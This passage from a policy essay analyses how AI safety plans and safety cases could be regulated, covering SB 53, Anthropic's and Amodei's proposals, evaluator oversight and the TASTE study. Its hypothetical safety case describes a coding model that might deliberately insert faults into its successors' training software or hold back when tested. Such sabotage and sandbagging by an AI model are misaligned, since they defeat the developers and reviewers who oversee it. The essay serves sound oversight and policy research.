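An AI regulator would have far fewer sites to visit, so it could examine each developer closely. It would still need people who understood the plans, and it would need them quickly, because a five-year queue would last longer than several generations of models.

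### A safety case for a coding model

A plan describes what a company will do. A safety case also argues, from evidence, that this will be enough. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to write changes to the software that trains its successors. The company claims that the model will not cause serious harm over the next three months by deliberately inserting faults. It supports this with four smaller claims:

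| Claim | Evidence | How an assessor might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't change the live software by itself | Outside experts tried to get round its restrictions and failed | The experts may have missed a way in |
| Reviewers catch nearly all deliberate faults | They caught all 300 faults that the company planted | This gives 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than 1% of faults like those |
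| The planted faults were as hard to spot as the model's own would be | A copy of the model wrote them and had instructions to hide them | The model may have held back |
| A fault that gets through won't do lasting harm | In rehearsals, staff restored an earlier copy of the software within an hour | A fault might damage the next model before anyone notices it |

The claims depend on one another. If the model tried to insert 200 faults and reviewers missed 1% of them, two would get through, so the company also needs the claim about lasting harm. The reviewers' perfect score is weak evidence if the planted faults were too easy to find. An assessor who doubts the third claim can ask for a harder test without reexamining the question of access.

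The company should also state what would invalidate the argument. This one would no longer hold if the company switched to a stronger model, or if reviewers had to check twice as many changes a day. Without stated conditions, the company might keep relying on a safety case long after its evidence was out of date.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking permission writes it. The company chooses the claims and has an incentive to leave out any that would be hard to support. In the example, no claim covers a fault that a human employee inserts on the model's advice, and an assessor who checked only the four rows would miss this gap.

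### SB 53 and the proposals for stronger laws

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how well California can enforce it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. They add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two accounts partly agree, because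 Singer and colleagues also think that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed tougher rules for its own industry in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to publish and follow a safety framework, certify every year that it had done so, and report on its risks at least every six months. The reports would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Each company would also have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

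The proposal is mostly management-based, but it includes an option that would work more like a performance standard. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents this as one possible approach and says there is much room for debate about the best one.

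Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for legislation combines compulsory risk assessments with outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. In the same outline, he suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

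That wait of 60 to 90 days is a design standard, since the company would have to pause regardless of its assessment results. An inspector could check compliance by comparing two dates, once someone had defined which models count as "much stronger". At the rate METR measured in November, the wait is more than half the time it takes for models' time horizons to double, so it would be a real setback for the company.

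| Law or proposal | Status | Main kind of rule | Other kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Enacted in September 2025 | Management-based: publish and follow a safety framework | A fixed deadline for reporting incidents |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | Management-based: framework, risk reports and outside evaluation | Possible penalties for a significant risk of catastrophe |
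| Amodei's outline | Proposal, November 2026 | Management-based: risk assessments and outside testing | A possible wait of 60 to 90 days |

### How specific should a rule be, and who should write it?

A law that requires a plan can leave nearly everything to the company or list dozens of things that the plan must contain. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose, using a scale that runs from broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper's "principles" include both performance standards and management-based rules, so the scale measures how detailed a rule is and does not correspond to Coglianese's four cells.

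The law should probably be no more detailed than people's understanding of the risk, and of what behaviour would reduce it, can support. A legislature that requires a specific precaution without that understanding may impose costs on companies without reducing any risk. The right level of detail may also depend on how much companies need legal certainty and how far their interests match the public's.

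Schuett and colleagues would make some rules more specific than others. They would keep the rules on dangerous-capability tests broad because the science is new and each company knows best how to bring out its own models' full capabilities. They would make reporting rules quite specific straight away, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

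They suggest that standards bodies set objectives for preventing misuse and let developers choose the techniques. One objective might be resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They point out that developers had mostly used human feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but that newer research on models' internal workings might offer something better. A rule requiring human feedback would have tied companies to the older technique.

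If the law requires only a justified safety plan, someone still has to supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues compare legislatures, regulators and the bodies that write voluntary standards by their expertise, their incentives, how quickly they can change a rule and how well those above can supervise them. Legislatures are usually the slowest to change a rule. Standards bodies can also be slow, and the companies they write for may dominate them. In 2024 none of the three knew enough to write detailed safety policies for frontier developers. Schuett and colleagues concluded that companies should write the policies under close supervision by regulators, who should quickly build their own expertise.

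SB 53 is slow to update. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update some of its key definitions. The final version instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and could keep its guidance current. This is faster but gives officials more power, so Anthropic's proposal also limits their discretion.

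Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators learn. Nuclear regulation in the United States went the other way. Regulators began with detailed requirements, which companies found burdensome and which did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s they moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference from AI: the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies, which is a good reason to begin with broad rules but does not justify keeping them broad permanently.

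### The seven assumptions in 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, and say that anyone who rejects them might prefer more detailed rules. Events in 2026 are relevant to most of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and models gained far more control over their written reasoning within months | Yes |
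| Many safety practices are new | A method that worked very well on small models produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes |
| Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Google DeepMind improved debate training, and Anthropic automated the search for new methods | Mostly, although outsiders such as METR devised important tests |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Anthropic redacted key evidence from a METR study, but Google voluntarily disclosed its own training accident | Yes, though not on every point |
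| Regulators lack expertise and information | US bank supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance | Yes |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Few regulators have tried to judge a frontier developer's safety plan | Unclear |
| Frontier developers can cope with uncertain rules | Anthropic proposed penalties for "significant risk" without giving a number | Probably, for large companies |

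Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to start with broad principles, but they also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. By their own reasoning, a regulator should then be more specific, unless it can watch closely how companies apply the principles. They choose close supervision. If supervision fails, companies can interpret broad principles in their own favour, which may be worse than an imperfect rule that an inspector can enforce. The case for starting with broad principles therefore depends on whether regulators can judge what companies do, and the evidence that they can is the thinnest of all.

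### A standard that nobody has stated

Developers can reasonably complain that they can't meet a standard nobody has stated. One principle Schuett and colleagues suggest is to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". A company could spend a year on its plan and learn only after an accident that the regulator had a different level in mind.

Food and chemical regulators have faced this problem too. The Massachusetts law requires factories to evaluate "appropriate technologies", but Coglianese and Lazer point out that the company and the inspector may not know which technologies are appropriate. The inspector may then enforce the law arbitrarily, or grow too close to the company and interpret every ambiguity in its favour.

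A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by listing the topics a plan must cover without dictating what the plan says about them. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents requires written instructions for eight situations, including start-up, emergency shutdown and what to do when conditions are abnormal. A similar rule for AI training could require instructions for pausing a training run, responding to an alarm from a monitor and returning to an earlier copy of a model. It could also require the company to name who may order each step. An inspector can see at once whether an instruction is missing, even if judging its quality takes longer.

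Non-binding guidance can supply more detail. The FDA publishes control measures that fish processors may adopt, and a processor that prefers its own must show scientifically that they work. But companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, as US banks did with the 2011 guidance on models.

The regulator could also approve each plan before the company acts on it. Canada did this for fish processors while the United States did not, and Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money and the number of sites. Advance approval should be affordable for AI because there are only a few frontier developers. A company would also learn whether its plan was acceptable before spending heavily on training. If each review took six months, however, developers would either keep using old plans to avoid the delay or train models under plans that nobody had reviewed.

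### One plan for the regulator and another for the company

Critics also worry that a company could write a plan to satisfy the law and then not follow it. For example, it might promise to investigate every alarm from its monitors, then ignore most of them in the weeks before a release.

A careful evaluator has a good chance of catching this. Suppose a company breaks one in five of the commitments in its plan. An evaluator picks 20 at random and asks for the dated records that show the company kept each one. The chance of finding at least one breach is

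1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

if the records are genuine. Sampling works much better here than it does for rare deception or contamination, because a company that really follows a different plan will depart from the official one often.

The evaluator has to see the right records, though. Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions, but it doesn't specifically give them training logs or internal messages. Without those, an evaluator could test whether the company's account is consistent, as Ranbaxy's false stability reports were, but would find it hard to check whether it is true.

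Evaluators also need a reason to be strict. Coglianese and Lazer expect evaluators chosen and paid by companies to be a little more lenient than government inspectors, and the regulator then has to supervise the evaluators as well as the companies. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that the industry could pay for them through a common fund. Random assignment would help most, because evaluators could no longer win future contracts by being lenient.

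Hazards that a company leaves out of its plan are much harder to catch. As Coglianese and Lazer observe, a company knows about dangers that an outsider would miss, and this knowledge is the main reason to let it write the plan but also allows it to hide those dangers. Checking a sample of the plan's commitments won't reveal a danger the plan never mentions. Employees may be the only people who know about it, and a former employee exposed Ranbaxy. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith and prohibit false or misleading statements about compliance.

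An agency's enforcement powers affect how a safety-plan requirement would work. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse of authority, the law might let the agency act only on a list of violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could then object that an evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. But if a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no grounds to intervene. This limit would protect companies from political pressure, but it would also make the evaluator's judgement close to final.

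### Can assessors tell a good plan from a bad one?

Research on judging AI safety proposals suggests how reliable that judgement might be. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. A coin toss would agree half the time, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is weak evidence that even the best model does better than chance.

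Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models that can do a growing share of AI research evidently can't yet be trusted to judge which safety research is worth doing. These results are a strong reason for regulators, even those short of staff, not to rely on a model's assessment of developers' safety plans.

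The human figure is better but still uncomfortably low for a legal decision. If two reviewers each match the labels 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 35% of pairs. A company's permission to release a model could then depend on who reviewed it. Taking the majority view of three reviewers would raise agreement with the labels to about 87%, but reviewers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

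The labels are also expert opinions, and a proposal that most experts like may still fail. Food inspectors could eventually check their opinion of a plan against the amount of salmonella in the meat, but an assessor of a plan to prevent deception may never find out whether it worked.

The judges in *TASTE* compared research proposals, while a regulator would have to decide whether one company's precautions are good enough. That is harder in one respect, because the regulator would have no second plan to compare it with. But unlike the judges, the regulator could question the company, demand new tests and reject a single weak claim in a safety case.

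A regulator could test its assessors before giving their verdicts legal force. It could take 100 realistic safety cases, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and count how many flaws the assessors find and how many sound cases they reject. In the coding example, the planted flaw might be a set of test faults that are far too easy to spot. Assessors who missed most of the flaws could still check whether companies follow their plans, as the meat inspectors did, but the regulator should not let them certify that a plan is good enough.
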